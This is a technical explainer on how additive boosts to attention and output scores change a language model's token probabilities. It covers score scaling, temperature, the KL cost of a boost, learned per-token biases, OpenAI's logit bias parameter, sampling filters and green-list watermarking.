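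Probably no single factor suits every model, but letting the factor grow with length does seem to help. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model called HypeNet was better at finding a fact hidden in a long text when all scores were multiplied by 1.5 than with no scaling, and better still with a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position. *SharpDraft* (2026) starts from the goal of keeping the combined share of the top few tokens constant as the context grows, and derives a scaling rule that does this under certain assumptions.

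Scaling attention scores with text length changes the effect of a boost. Qwen's rule multiplies the scores by ln n/ln 8,192 once a text exceeds the training length, a factor of 1.23 at 65,536 tokens. A token that was 10 below the leader is then 12.3 below it, so a boost added after the scaling must be 12.3 rather than 10 to close the gap. If the boost is added before a multiplication by s·ln n, it is scaled too, and it multiplies the token's odds by e^(b·s·ln n), or n^(b·s). A boost of 1/s then gives a token about half the attention against equal rivals at any length, so it doesn't need adjusting for longer prompts.

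### How far apart the scores are

The other reason for a low starting share is a low score. The boost that a token needs to reach 50% splits neatly into two parts:

b = (gap to the highest-scoring rival) + ln(number of effective rivals)

Here each rival counts as e^(−g), where g is its distance below the highest-scoring rival. The best rival and any tied with it count as 1, while a rival 5 points lower counts as less than 0.01. Item D from the earlier example is 3 points below A, and its rivals A, B and C count as 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503. D therefore needs a boost of 3 + ln 1.503, or 3.41, which cancels its log-odds of −3.41.

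The boost a token needs depends mainly on the number of rivals when the scores are close together, and on the gap to the leader when they differ by tens. A token 30 below a single leader has a share of about 9 in 100 trillion. A boost of 5 raises that to only about 1 in 70 billion, so the token still has no practical effect on the read-out.

It is harder to say how wide the gaps are in real models, because most published figures cover only the highest score. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) tracks the highest attention score in each head, after the division by √d. In one training run of a model with 53 billion parameters, the highest score quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable.

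A maximum score of 1,000 does not mean that the gaps between scores are wide. If all the scores in a head were close to 1,000, softmax would cancel the part they share, and a boost of 5 would have its usual effect. If one token scored 1,000 and the rest scored hundreds less, that token would take practically all the attention, and boosting any other token by 5 would have almost no effect.

When Bae and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, the average size of its raw dot products, over all layers, heads and positions, fell steadily. This need not contradict the finding about maxima, since a few extreme heads hardly affect an average over all of them.

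*Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026) measures the gaps to find what range of scores optical hardware for softmax would have to handle. For each query, the researchers took every score more than 12 below the highest and raised it to exactly 12 below. In 99% of cases, this changed the shares by a total of at most about 0.0004. The models were small enough to run in 1.24 gigabytes of memory, so the figure may not hold for large ones. In these models, tokens more than 12 below the highest-scoring token together received almost no attention. Such a token would need a boost of more than 12 to match it.

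### How model builders limit the scores

Developers have two common ways of keeping attention scores from growing too large in training, and both affect how much a boost can do.

After each training step, the Kimi Team's QK-Clip method checks the highest score S that each head produced. If S is above a threshold, which was 100 for Kimi K2, the method multiplies the head's query and key matrices each by √(100/S). If a head reached 400, both matrices are halved, so every dot product, and every gap between them, shrinks to a quarter of its size. A boost of 5 can then close a gap that previously needed a boost of 20.

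QK-Clip treats each head separately because only a few heads have exploding scores. In Kimi K2, the maximum score rose quickly to the cap of 100, stayed there for about 30% of training, and then fell to a stable range while the cap remained unchanged. The cap applies only during training, so a boost added later can still take a score past 100.

The second method, query-key normalisation, rescales each query and key before the head takes their dot product. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 among the models that use it. Usually, the head divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, giving it a length of √d, and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

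If the gains are all 1, the normalised query and key each have length √d, so their dot product lies between −d and d. Dividing by √d gives a score between −√d and √d. With d = 128, scores range from −11.3 to 11.3, so the gap between two scores can't exceed 22.6. Larger gains widen this range. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), the query and key gains both start at 2, which makes the limits four times as wide. Normalisation therefore still allows large gaps, but the learned gains set a limit that is the same for every input.

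Without normalisation, the length of the query acts like a temperature. The dot product of a query and a key equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of a query therefore doubles all its scores and the gaps between them, so closing a gap takes a boost twice as large. The same boost can affect two tokens in the same head quite differently, even if their queries point in the same direction. Normalisation removes most of this variation, which should make the effect of a fixed boost more predictable.

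The length of a key has a different effect, because it changes one token's scores for every query. That resembles a boost, but a longer key multiplies the token's score, raising positive scores and lowering negative ones, while a boost adds the same amount to both. Tao and colleagues tested whether models use key lengths by swapping them between tokens at the same position in different texts. The swap raised the loss by 0.188 in a model with 190 million parameters and ordinary attention, but by only 0.00012 in one with query-key normalisation. In ordinary models, the length of a token's key does seem to hold useful information about the token, which normalisation discards.

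The Kimi Team wrote that they could not use normalisation because Kimi K2 saves memory by storing compressed keys and never builds the full keys when it generates text. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, have since found a way around this. The gains are fixed after training, so the model can fold them into the query. It then needs to store only one extra number for each token and group of heads, 1 divided by the key's root mean square. In models with 400 million parameters, normalisation kept the maximum scores lower than QK-Clip did and raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 44.75% to 46.33%. Han and colleagues have not tried it on a model near the size of Kimi K2.

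### Where the boost enters the calculation

A boost of 5 has the effects in the table at the start of this section only if the model adds it immediately before softmax. In attention, the model adds the mask after dividing the scores by √d, so a boost in the mask keeps its full size. The boost that He and colleagues use is added at the same point.

Attention divides the raw dot product by √d, so a boost b added before that division shrinks to b/√d. With d = 128, a boost of 5 becomes 0.44, and its multiplier falls from 148 to 1.56. A token with a 1% share would rise to 1.5% instead of 60%. A boost added before the division would have to be 56.6 to have the full effect. When someone reports that an attention boost did nothing, it is worth checking first whether the boost was added before the division.

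At the output, the scores are divided by the temperature T, so a boost b added before the division acts as b/T. A boost of 5 acts as 10 at T = 0.5 and as 2.5 at T = 2. Lowering the temperature doesn't always make a boost more effective, because the temperature also divides the gaps between tokens. A boost of 5 closes a gap of exactly 5 at any temperature, but the temperature changes how sharply the boosted token's share responds on either side of the point where the boost equals the gap. The next table shows this for two tokens, where the boosted one starts 4 below the other.

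| Boost | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | about 0 | never chosen |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | about 0 | never chosen |
| 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0.005% | never chosen |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 5 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% | always chosen |

If a token's score is 4 below its rival's, a boost of 3 added before dividing by the temperature T gives the token better odds at T = 1 than at T = 0.5, while a boost of 5 gives it better odds at T = 0.5. A boost added after the division always multiplies the odds by e^b, but the gap it has to close widens as the temperature falls, reaching 40 at T = 0.1.

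Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. An output boost then has no effect on which token is chosen until it closes the gap to the highest-scoring token, after which the boosted token is always chosen. In the example with items A to D, D is 3 below A. A boost of 2.9 on D raises its share from 3% to 38% but leaves the output unchanged, while a boost of 3.1 makes D the output.

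Under greedy decoding, a token can win with a much smaller boost than it needs for a 50% share, because the leading token may have far less than half. Suppose the leader has 20%, the chosen token has 1%, and many other tokens divide the rest. The gap between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, here ln 20, or about 3.0. A boost of 3.0 therefore ties the two tokens at about 17% each, and any larger boost puts the chosen token ahead. Reaching 50% would take a boost of about 4.6.

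The chosen token's gap to the highest-scoring token also changes from step to step. Under greedy decoding, a boost of 3 does not change the output when the chosen token trails by 3.5, but gets it selected when it trails by 2.5. If a developer boosts several tokens by the same amount, only the highest-scoring of them can be selected at each step, since the boost does not change their order.

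## How large a boost overrides a learned preference, and what it costs

A boost puts a token ahead of the model's first choice only if it is larger than the gap between their scores. That gap is the model's learned preference, and anyone who can see the two tokens' probabilities can compute it:

score gap = ln(p_top / p_target)

Here p_top is the probability of the model's first choice and p_target is that of the token someone wants instead.

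Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" 98% and "Lyon" 0.01%. The gap between their scores is ln 9,800, or about 9.2. A boost of 9 on "Lyon" leaves "Paris" slightly ahead, while a boost of 10 raises "Lyon" to 69%. Now suppose that after "My sister moved to", the model gives "London" 12% and "Lyon" 4%, a gap of only 1.1. The same boost of 10 makes "Lyon" 99.9% likely. A boost large enough to override the model's strong preference for "Paris" therefore also makes the model choose "Lyon" almost everywhere else the word fits.

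### A boost as a change of prior odds

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In logarithms, the two parts add:

log-odds after the evidence = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

For a language model, the hypotheses are two candidate next tokens and the evidence is the context. A boost adds b to the left side in every context. This has the same effect as making the boosted token e^b times as common relative to the other token before considering the context, while leaving the evidence from the context unchanged.

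Strong evidence from the context can still outweigh a boost. Adding 3 to the score for "flower" multiplies its odds by about 20. After "She bought some", where "flower" and "flour" might start out even, the odds become about 20 to 1 for "flower". In a bread recipe where "flour" was ahead by 10,000 to 1, "flour" is still ahead by about 500 to 1.

The comparison with Bayes' rule holds only within a single step, because a Bayesian counts a prior once, while a fixed output boost applies again at every token. In a 200-token text, the boost raises the odds of "flower" at all 200 positions, including those where the word doesn't belong.

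Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the same idea on a different intervention. Activation steering adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength m, to a model's internal vectors partway through the network. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 example answers from a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

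log-odds = a·m + c + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and a, c, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Steering adds a·m whatever the examples are, and the examples add evidence, with each new one adding less than the last. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the persona needed to win at each strength, with a correlation of 0.97.

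An output boost on "Yes" would fit such a formula by construction, since it is added after the network has processed the context. It is more surprising that a vector added inside the network fits it too. However, very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### The least distorting way to reach a target

Suppose a developer wants a set of tokens to have a joint share of τ, and the model gives it a smaller share, M. There are many ways to make up the difference. The developer could give it all to one token in the set, for example, or take it all from one token outside. Boosting every token in the set by the same amount changes the distribution least, as measured by KL divergence. The proof separates the change in the set's total from the changes within each group:

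1. Let p be the original distribution and q any distribution that gives the set a share of τ. For a token i in the set, p_i is M times the token's share within the set, and q_i is τ times its new share within the set.
2. So ln(q_i/p_i) is ln(τ/M) plus the logarithm of the change in the token's share within the set. The same holds for tokens outside, with 1−τ and 1−M.
3. Averaging over q gives the divergence: τ·ln(τ/M) + (1−τ)·ln((1−τ)/(1−M)) + τ·(divergence within the set) + (1−τ)·(divergence outside it).
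4. The first two terms depend only on M and τ. The last two are never negative, and they are zero only when q keeps all the original ratios within each group, as a uniform boost does.

The minimum cost is therefore

cost = τ·ln(τ/M) + (1−τ)·ln((1−τ)/(1−M))

The answer is the same if the developer only needs a share of at least τ, because the cost rises as the share moves further above M.

In the earlier example, items C and D had a joint share of 11.9%, and adding 2 to both scores raised it to 50%. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the original. Raising only D until the pair reaches 50%, with C held at 8.7%, gives a divergence of 0.77 nats.

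For a target of 99%, the boost and the cost depend on the starting share as follows:

| Starting share M | Boost needed | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 2.22 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 4.50 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 6.78 |

Raising a token's probability from 50% to 99% produces a KL divergence from the original distribution of 0.99 × ln 1.98 + 0.01 × ln 0.02, or 0.64 nats. Starting from 1% takes twice the boost but produces seven times the divergence, 0.99 × ln 99 + 0.01 × ln(1/99), or 4.50 nats. At 4.5 nats, the tokens drawn after the boost are typically about 90 times as probable under the boosted distribution as under the original, since e^4.5 is about 90. Divergence adds up over a text, so 100 tokens at 0.64 nats each total 64 nats.

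As the target probability τ approaches 100%, the required boost grows without limit, but the KL divergence from the original distribution approaches −ln M, which is 4.61 nats when the starting probability M is 1%. Going from 99% to certainty adds only 0.1 nats.

The derivative of the divergence with respect to τ is log-odds(τ) − log-odds(M), which is the boost itself. At a boost of 5, one more percentage point of share adds about 0.05 nats. This matters when someone needs a certain average share over a whole text, however it varies from step to step. If one step had a larger boost than another, moving some of the increase in share to the step with the smaller boost would reduce the total divergence. For a fixed series of contexts, the total is therefore smallest when every step has the same boost. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) sets up this problem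 for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let someone with a key recognise a model's text. A common kind boosts a secret set of tokens at each step. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) proves that, under a limit on the divergence at one step, boosting every token in the set equally gives the set its largest share.

These results reflect harm only as well as KL divergence measures it. KL divergence depends on the tokens' probabilities and not their meanings, so moving probability from "grey" to "gray" gives the same KL divergence as moving it from "grey" to "seven" if the probabilities are the same.

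### Does the cost predict worse text?

Deng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on two models, the small OPT-125M and the much larger Qwen3-8B. They divided each model's vocabulary into 16 groups and used six watermarking schedules on each model, making 12 model-schedule pairs. Each schedule determines which groups to boost at each step.

For each pair, they took ordinary text the model had written in response to 256 questions and computed the average minimum cost of giving the chosen tokens a 99% share. Then they generated new text with a fixed boost of 20, which makes the chosen tokens nearly certain, and measured its perplexity under the original model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(probability) per token. A perplexity of 10 means the tokens typically had a probability of about one in ten. The table gives the boosted text's perplexity as a multiple of the ordinary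 text's.

| Tokens boosted at each step | OPT: cost | OPT: perplexity | Qwen: cost | Qwen: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same half of the vocabulary | 1.14 | × 0.91 | 2.34 | × 3.6 |
| Two halves in alternation | 0.96 | × 1.4 | 2.37 | × 4.0 |
| A half that depends on the preceding text | 0.94 | × 1.9 | 2.46 | × 4.9 |
| Mostly 7/16, with 1/8 at every eighth step | 1.35 | × 3.1 | 3.30 | × 8.7 |
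| Four quarters in a repeating pattern | 1.96 | × 3.1 | 4.60 | × 10.7 |
| A quarter that depends on the preceding text | 1.93 | × 3.7 | 4.60 | × 13.2 |

Over the 12 pairs, the cost correlated with the logarithm of the perplexity multiple at 0.929. Part of this correlation comes from the difference between the models, since Qwen has higher values than OPT in every row. The correlation was 0.955 for Qwen alone and 0.741 for OPT alone, with only six points each.

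If half the vocabulary always had half the probability, the penalty would be 0.64 nats. The averages for the half-vocabulary schedules are higher, about 1 nat on OPT and 2.4 on Qwen, because the chosen half sometimes excludes the model's most likely token. The penalty can then be several nats, but it is close to zero when that token is included. Qwen's average is probably higher because a more capable model more often puts nearly all its probability on one token.

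Deng and colleagues also replaced the fixed boost of 20 with the smallest boost that raised the share to 99% at each step. The average boost fell to about 5, but perplexity hardly changed, from 19.94 to 19.92 on OPT and from 15.53 to 15.57 on Qwen. The cost formula predicts this, since nearly all the cost comes before the share reaches 99%.

An adapter, a small set of trained weights added to the frozen model, can reduce the boost needed. It receives a summary of which likely tokens are in the chosen set and learns to prefer those that suit the context. A boost then adds whatever probability the chosen tokens still lack. The adapter cut the average boost from 4.78 to 3.64 on OPT and from 5.09 to 4.11 on Qwen, while at least 99.8% of the tokens still came from the chosen sets.

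Compared with the fixed boost, perplexity fell by an average of 46.3% on OPT but only 5.2% on Qwen, where it rose under two of the six schedules. The OPT figure may overstate the improvement, because text that is more predictable than the model's normal writing may be repetitive. Under three schedules, the adapted model's text had a perplexity between 3.2 and 7.5, compared with about 8.5 for ordinary OPT text.

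### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write answers that earn a high reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and it is unrelated to the β in the derivation of softmax. The best possible model under this objective has the same form as a boosted distribution:

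new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward divided by β is a boost, applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. Let p be the original probability of an answer, q the new one and R the reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the derivative R − β·(ln(q/p) + 1) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives ln q = ln p + R/β + a constant, and normalising removes the constant.

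With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. A correct answer with a reward of 1 can therefore overtake a wrong one that was originally up to 22,000 times as likely. In general, the answer with the higher reward overtakes the other if the reward difference is larger than β times the score gap.

An ordinary output boost is the one-step case. If the reward is 1 for choosing a token from a set and 0 otherwise, the optimum is to add 1/β to the score of every token in that set, so a boost of 5 is optimal when β is 0.2.

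The formula also explains a common complaint about reinforcement learning, that it makes a model's answers less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective's optimum itself lacks variety when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by 22,000, so nearly all the probability goes to whatever scores highest. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio at any β, just as two equally boosted tokens do, so a correct solution that was 100 times as likely as another before training is still 100 times as likely at the optimum. To even them out, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of the rarer good answer. By the formula, making the two equally likely takes an extra reward of β × ln 100, which is β times the score gap.

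The formula describes the optimum of the intended objective, but real training may not reach that optimum or even optimize that objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine how common software estimates the penalty from samples. In the usual implementation of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, the updates do not on average follow the slope of the intended objective. Shah and colleagues trained models with β between 0.05 and 1 and found that estimators with unbiased updates produced better models, both on the kind of problem used in training and on others.

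### Why one fixed boost is weaker than training

Even if training amounts to a boost, a fixed boost for each token is a poor substitute for it. The reward applies to complete answers, while an output boost applies to single tokens, whose value depends on where they appear.

In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show that the ideal boost for a candidate token y at each step is ln Z, where Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over many answers that the original model completes from the text so far followed by y. This boost is ideal because multiplying each token's probability by its Z and normalising gives exactly the optimal model.

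Suppose that β is 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the model is about to write either "7" or "8". On one question, "7" leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and "8" only 10%, so the ideal boost for "7" relative to "8" is almost exactly ln 9, or about 2.2. On another question the percentages are reversed and the ideal boost is about −2.2. A fixed boost must be the same for both questions, and if the two kinds of question are equally common, the best value is zero. A fixed set of boosts matches the optimum only if the differences between tokens' ideal boosts are the same in every context.

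The changes that training makes vary a great deal between contexts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, giving each pair of models the same text. The next-token probabilities hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at the positions where the probabilities changed a lot, yet they barely changed at most of its occurrences.

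The few large changes accounted for the improvement. The team had the original model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but used the trained version's tokens wherever the two disagreed strongly. In the version with fewer changes, replacing under 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing a similar fraction of the trained model's tokens with the original's removed the gain. A fixed boost fits this pattern poorly because it applies the same correction at every step.

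In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added to the model's last layer. Only the output calculation comes after it, so the vector works much like a fixed boost to each token's score. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed more than half the performance gap between the original model and full training.

The vector mainly promoted "To" as the first token of the answer, and appending "To" to each prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of that gain. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was much smaller and the favoured word was "Step". Under greedy decoding, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector kept acting after the first token and did harm there.

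Constant vectors can work much better when they are added in earlier layers. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that vectors trained in every layer recover the mathematics performance of fully trained models. Later layers combine each vector with the context, so its effect on the output scores varies from step to step.

### Learning a boost for every token

Cohen and colleagues tried to find the best single set of output boosts, one for each token in the vocabulary. Their method is meant for people who can use a model only through a company's interface, without access to the weights. It needs sampled answers, a reward for each answer and the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

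The paper estimates Z for each token from ordinary answers, using inverse propensity scoring to correct for how often the token comes up. Whenever a token appears at a sampled position, its total grows by e^(reward/β) divided by the probability the model gave it there. The estimate of Z is that total divided by the number of sampled positions. Ideally, the paper would insert each token at random positions in many answers, let the model continue, and average e^(reward/β), but with 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, this would take far too many runs.

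To improve accuracy, they chose a reward that makes e^(reward/β) equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so β drops out. Suppose a token has a 2% chance at every position and appears 200 times in 10,000 samples, 60 of them in correct answers. Each of those 60 counts as 1/0.02, or 50, for a total of 3,000. Dividing by the 10,000 samples gives 0.30, the estimated chance of a correct answer after inserting the token. The boost is the logarithm of this estimate, after adding a small constant so that tokens with no correct answers don't get a boost of minus infinity. They then shift all the boosts to average zero, which doesn't change the shares.

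They tested the boosts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding:

| Test | Questions | Original model | With learned boosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45 | 22.2% | 28.9% |

Only the MATH result is clearly larger than chance variation, with a margin of about 1.3 points on each figure. The GSM8K gain of 0.9 points is well within its margin of 2.5 points. The GPQA gain is only three correct answers, from 10 to 13. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's when 32 clusters of similar tokens shared one boost each, so the useful information seems to be in individual tokens.

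For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA-GRPO, which applies GRPO to an adapter with about 10 million weights. They describe LoRA-GRPO as the stronger method, though on GPQA the model answered one more question correctly with it than with the boosts.

The learned boosts mostly affect the form of the answer. In text generated with them, they made 137 tokens more likely on average and 5,602 less likely. The tokens they promoted most included the end-of-text token and the word "Problem", which the test software treated as a signal to stop. Those they suppressed most included "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which tend to begin new exercises or copied web pages. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from stopping cleanly after the answer rather than from better mathematics.

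In a second experiment, the reward favoured short answers, and the researchers chose settings that kept accuracy close to the original. The table gives the average answer length on MATH, in tokens.

| Model | Original | Learned boosts | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 316 | 299 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The boosts shortened answers by 5% on Gemma and 8% on Llama. Qwen's answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and most must have reached it, so a modest shortening beyond that point would not have shown up. LoRA-GRPO shortened answers far more, in Gemma's case to little more than the bare result. However, LoRA-GRPO's reward required the short answer to be correct, while the reward for the boosts depended on length alone.

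Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed set of boosts improves the average reward if it is close enough to the ideal boosts in every context, but this condition is too strict for the guarantee to be of much practical use. For a reward of 0 or 1 and answers of 1,024 tokens, the square root of the summed squared errors over the whole vocabulary would have to stay below about 0.02 at every step. In the example with "7" and "8", the errors are about a hundred times that limit, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

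Cohen and colleagues note that fixed boosts carry no information about which theorem to use, which number is right or which steps the model can safely leave out. When the aim is shorter answers, the boosts can also suppress useful checking, and "Check" was among the suppressed words. The researchers recommend the method for cases where training the model's weights is impossible, not as a replacement for training.

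They also warn that the estimates are unreliable for rare tokens, so some meaningless tokens ended up with positive boosts. The correction for probability is right on average, but a typical sample can be far off. Suppose a token is nearly certain at 1% of positions and has a one-in-a-billion chance at the rest. A million samples will almost certainly miss the one-in-a-billion cases, each of which would have counted a billion times, so the estimate will be about 100 times too low.

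## Boosting chosen words at the output

A developer can choose a few words and set their boosts by hand, which is simpler than estimating a boost for every token, as Cohen and colleagues did. OpenAI lets developers do this with its logit bias parameter. The developer lists token IDs in the request and assigns each a value from −100 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the system adds these values to the model's scores before it samples a token.

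### Why most of the range bans or commands

Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by 2.7, adding 5 multiplies them by 148, and adding 100 multiplies them by about 3 × 10^43. OpenAI says that adding values between −1 and 1 makes a token less or more likely, while adding values like −100 or 100 bans it or makes it the only choice.

The values between the extremes are less gradual than the scale suggests. A boost of only 18.4 raises a one-in-a-million token to 99%. A boost of 20 therefore virtually guarantees almost any token that is even slightly plausible, and everything from 20 to 100, four fifths of the positive half of the scale, usually has the same effect. A boost of −20 divides a token's odds by about 485 million, so even a token that starts at 99% falls to about one in five million. For words that already fit the context, the useful range for fine adjustment is roughly −10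 to 10, a tenth of the scale. The extreme values provide a safety margin, since a boost of 100 fails only if the token's score is about 100 or more below that of the highest-scoring alternative.

If several tokens each get a boost of 100, they share nearly all the probability in their original ratios. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 3% and "No" 1%, with the rest going to the first tokens of longer answers. Adding 100 to both scores makes "Yes" 75% likely and "No" 25%. This forces the form of the answer but leaves the choice between the two words to the model. The developer must also limit the answer to one token, because the boost would otherwise apply again at the next step.

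OpenAI's help page gives an example of a smaller boost. The user asks the model to finish the sentence "To reheat the soup, use a", and the developer adds 5 to the score of " microwave", with the leading space. If the word starts at 0.1%, this raises it to 13%. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 60%, and if it starts at 10%, to 94%. How strongly the same boost steers the model therefore depends on the word's starting probability. OpenAI suggests a smaller value if the model repeats "microwave" too often.

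### Which models accept a boost

The help page limits logit bias to "supported Chat Completions models" without naming them. Chat Completions is one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for generating text; OpenAI recommends the other, Responses, for new projects. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists Chat Completions support for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but they may still not accept a boost. OpenAI warns that parameter support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

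Reasoning models seem unlikely to accept logit bias. GPT-6 Astra rejects custom values for temperature and top-p, and does not return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove those settings whenever a model in the family uses reasoning, though it does not mention logit bias. In documentation from the time of o3 and o4-mini, Microsoft listed logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models did not support. The models most likely to accept it are therefore older ones without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI lists without a shutdown date.

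Support can also depend on other settings. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reports in a code comment that logit bias worked on one GPT-5 chat model only with a temperature of 0 or 1 and a top-p of 1. OpenAI has since deprecated that model. Developers can test a model by sending it one request with a boost of 100 on an unlikely token. If the model writes anything else, the boost is not working.

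### From the boost to the sampled token

People who run an open-weight model themselves have all the scores and can boost any token. But the boost is only the first of several changes that their software makes before it picks a token. The usual order is:

1. Add the boosts.
2. Divide every score by the temperature.
3. Remove unlikely tokens with a filter.
4. Apply softmax to the remaining tokens and draw one at random.

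The two common filters are top-k and top-p. Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their combined probability is at least p. Some programs filter before they divide the scores by the temperature, which can change which tokens top-p keeps.

The top-p filter can still remove a boosted token. The table shows items A to D at each of these steps, with a boost of 1.5 on D, a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9.

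| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| After the boost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the temperature | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share before filtering | 83.1% | 11.2% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Share after filtering | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0 | 0 |

A and B together have 94.3% of the probability, so the filter stops there and D cannot be sampled. At a temperature of 1, the same boost would have given D 12.9%, and D would have passed the filter.

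Top-p sampling always keeps a token whose probability, after the boost and temperature are applied, is above 1 − p, because the discarded tokens' probabilities can't add up to more than 1 − p. With a top-p of 0.9, this guarantee applies above 10%. At a temperature of 1, a boost of about 4.7 raises a token from 0.1% to 10%. A smaller boost may be enough to keep the token if each of the other tokens is also unlikely.

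A boost normally raises a token's share smoothly, but under top-k the share jumps from zero when the token enters the top k. If k is 2 and the temperature is 1, a boost of 1.9 leaves D in third place, just behind B, with a share of zero. A boost of 2.1 puts D ahead of B and raises D's share to 28.9%, while B's drops to zero.

Filters can also make a strongly boosted word certain to be chosen. In the microwave example, the boost raised the word's probability from 10% to 94%. A top-p filter set to 0.9 would then remove every other token, so the model would write "microwave" every time.

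If the boost came after the filter instead, D could not be chosen, however large the boost. With a top-p of 0.9, the filter would keep A, B and C based on the unboosted scores and set D's score to minus infinity, which adding 100 would not change.

### A watermark made of small boosts

The best measurements of a small output boost come from watermarking. A watermark has to change the text enough for a detector to notice but not enough to spoil it, so its designers have good reason to measure both effects. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list method, which works as follows at each step:

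1. The model computes its scores as usual.
2. The software turns the previous token into a number with a hash function and uses it to start a random number generator. In the private version, a secret key also goes into the calculation.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a boost, δ, to the score of every green token, then applies softmax and samples.

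The lists change with the previous token, so no word is permanently favoured. A detector with the key can rebuild every list from the text and count the green tokens without running the model. In ordinary writing, the green share should be about γ.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and δ is 2. If the model's probabilities are spread thinly over many tokens, the green list starts with about half the probability, and the boost raises that to 88.1%. About 176 of every 200 tokens would then be green.

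Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested these settings by having OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, continue about 500 extracts from news-like web pages for 200 tokens each. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, or 80%. The shortfall comes from predictable words, which a boost of 2 hardly affects.

### Why predictable text resists the boost

The paper's example of a predictable word is "Obama" after "Barack". Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% and the word is on the red list. The green tokens together have about 0.05%. A boost of 2 raises their share to 0.4%, and the model still writes "Obama" more than 99% of the time. With a boost of 10, the green tokens would get 92%, and the model would usually write the wrong name.

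Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version of the watermark that never allows a red token, which is the same as an unlimited boost. Every token is then green, so 16 tokens are enough to detect the watermark. But the rule applies even where only one continuation is sensible, so the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red. The small boost influences the choice where the model has several good options and has little effect where it has only one.

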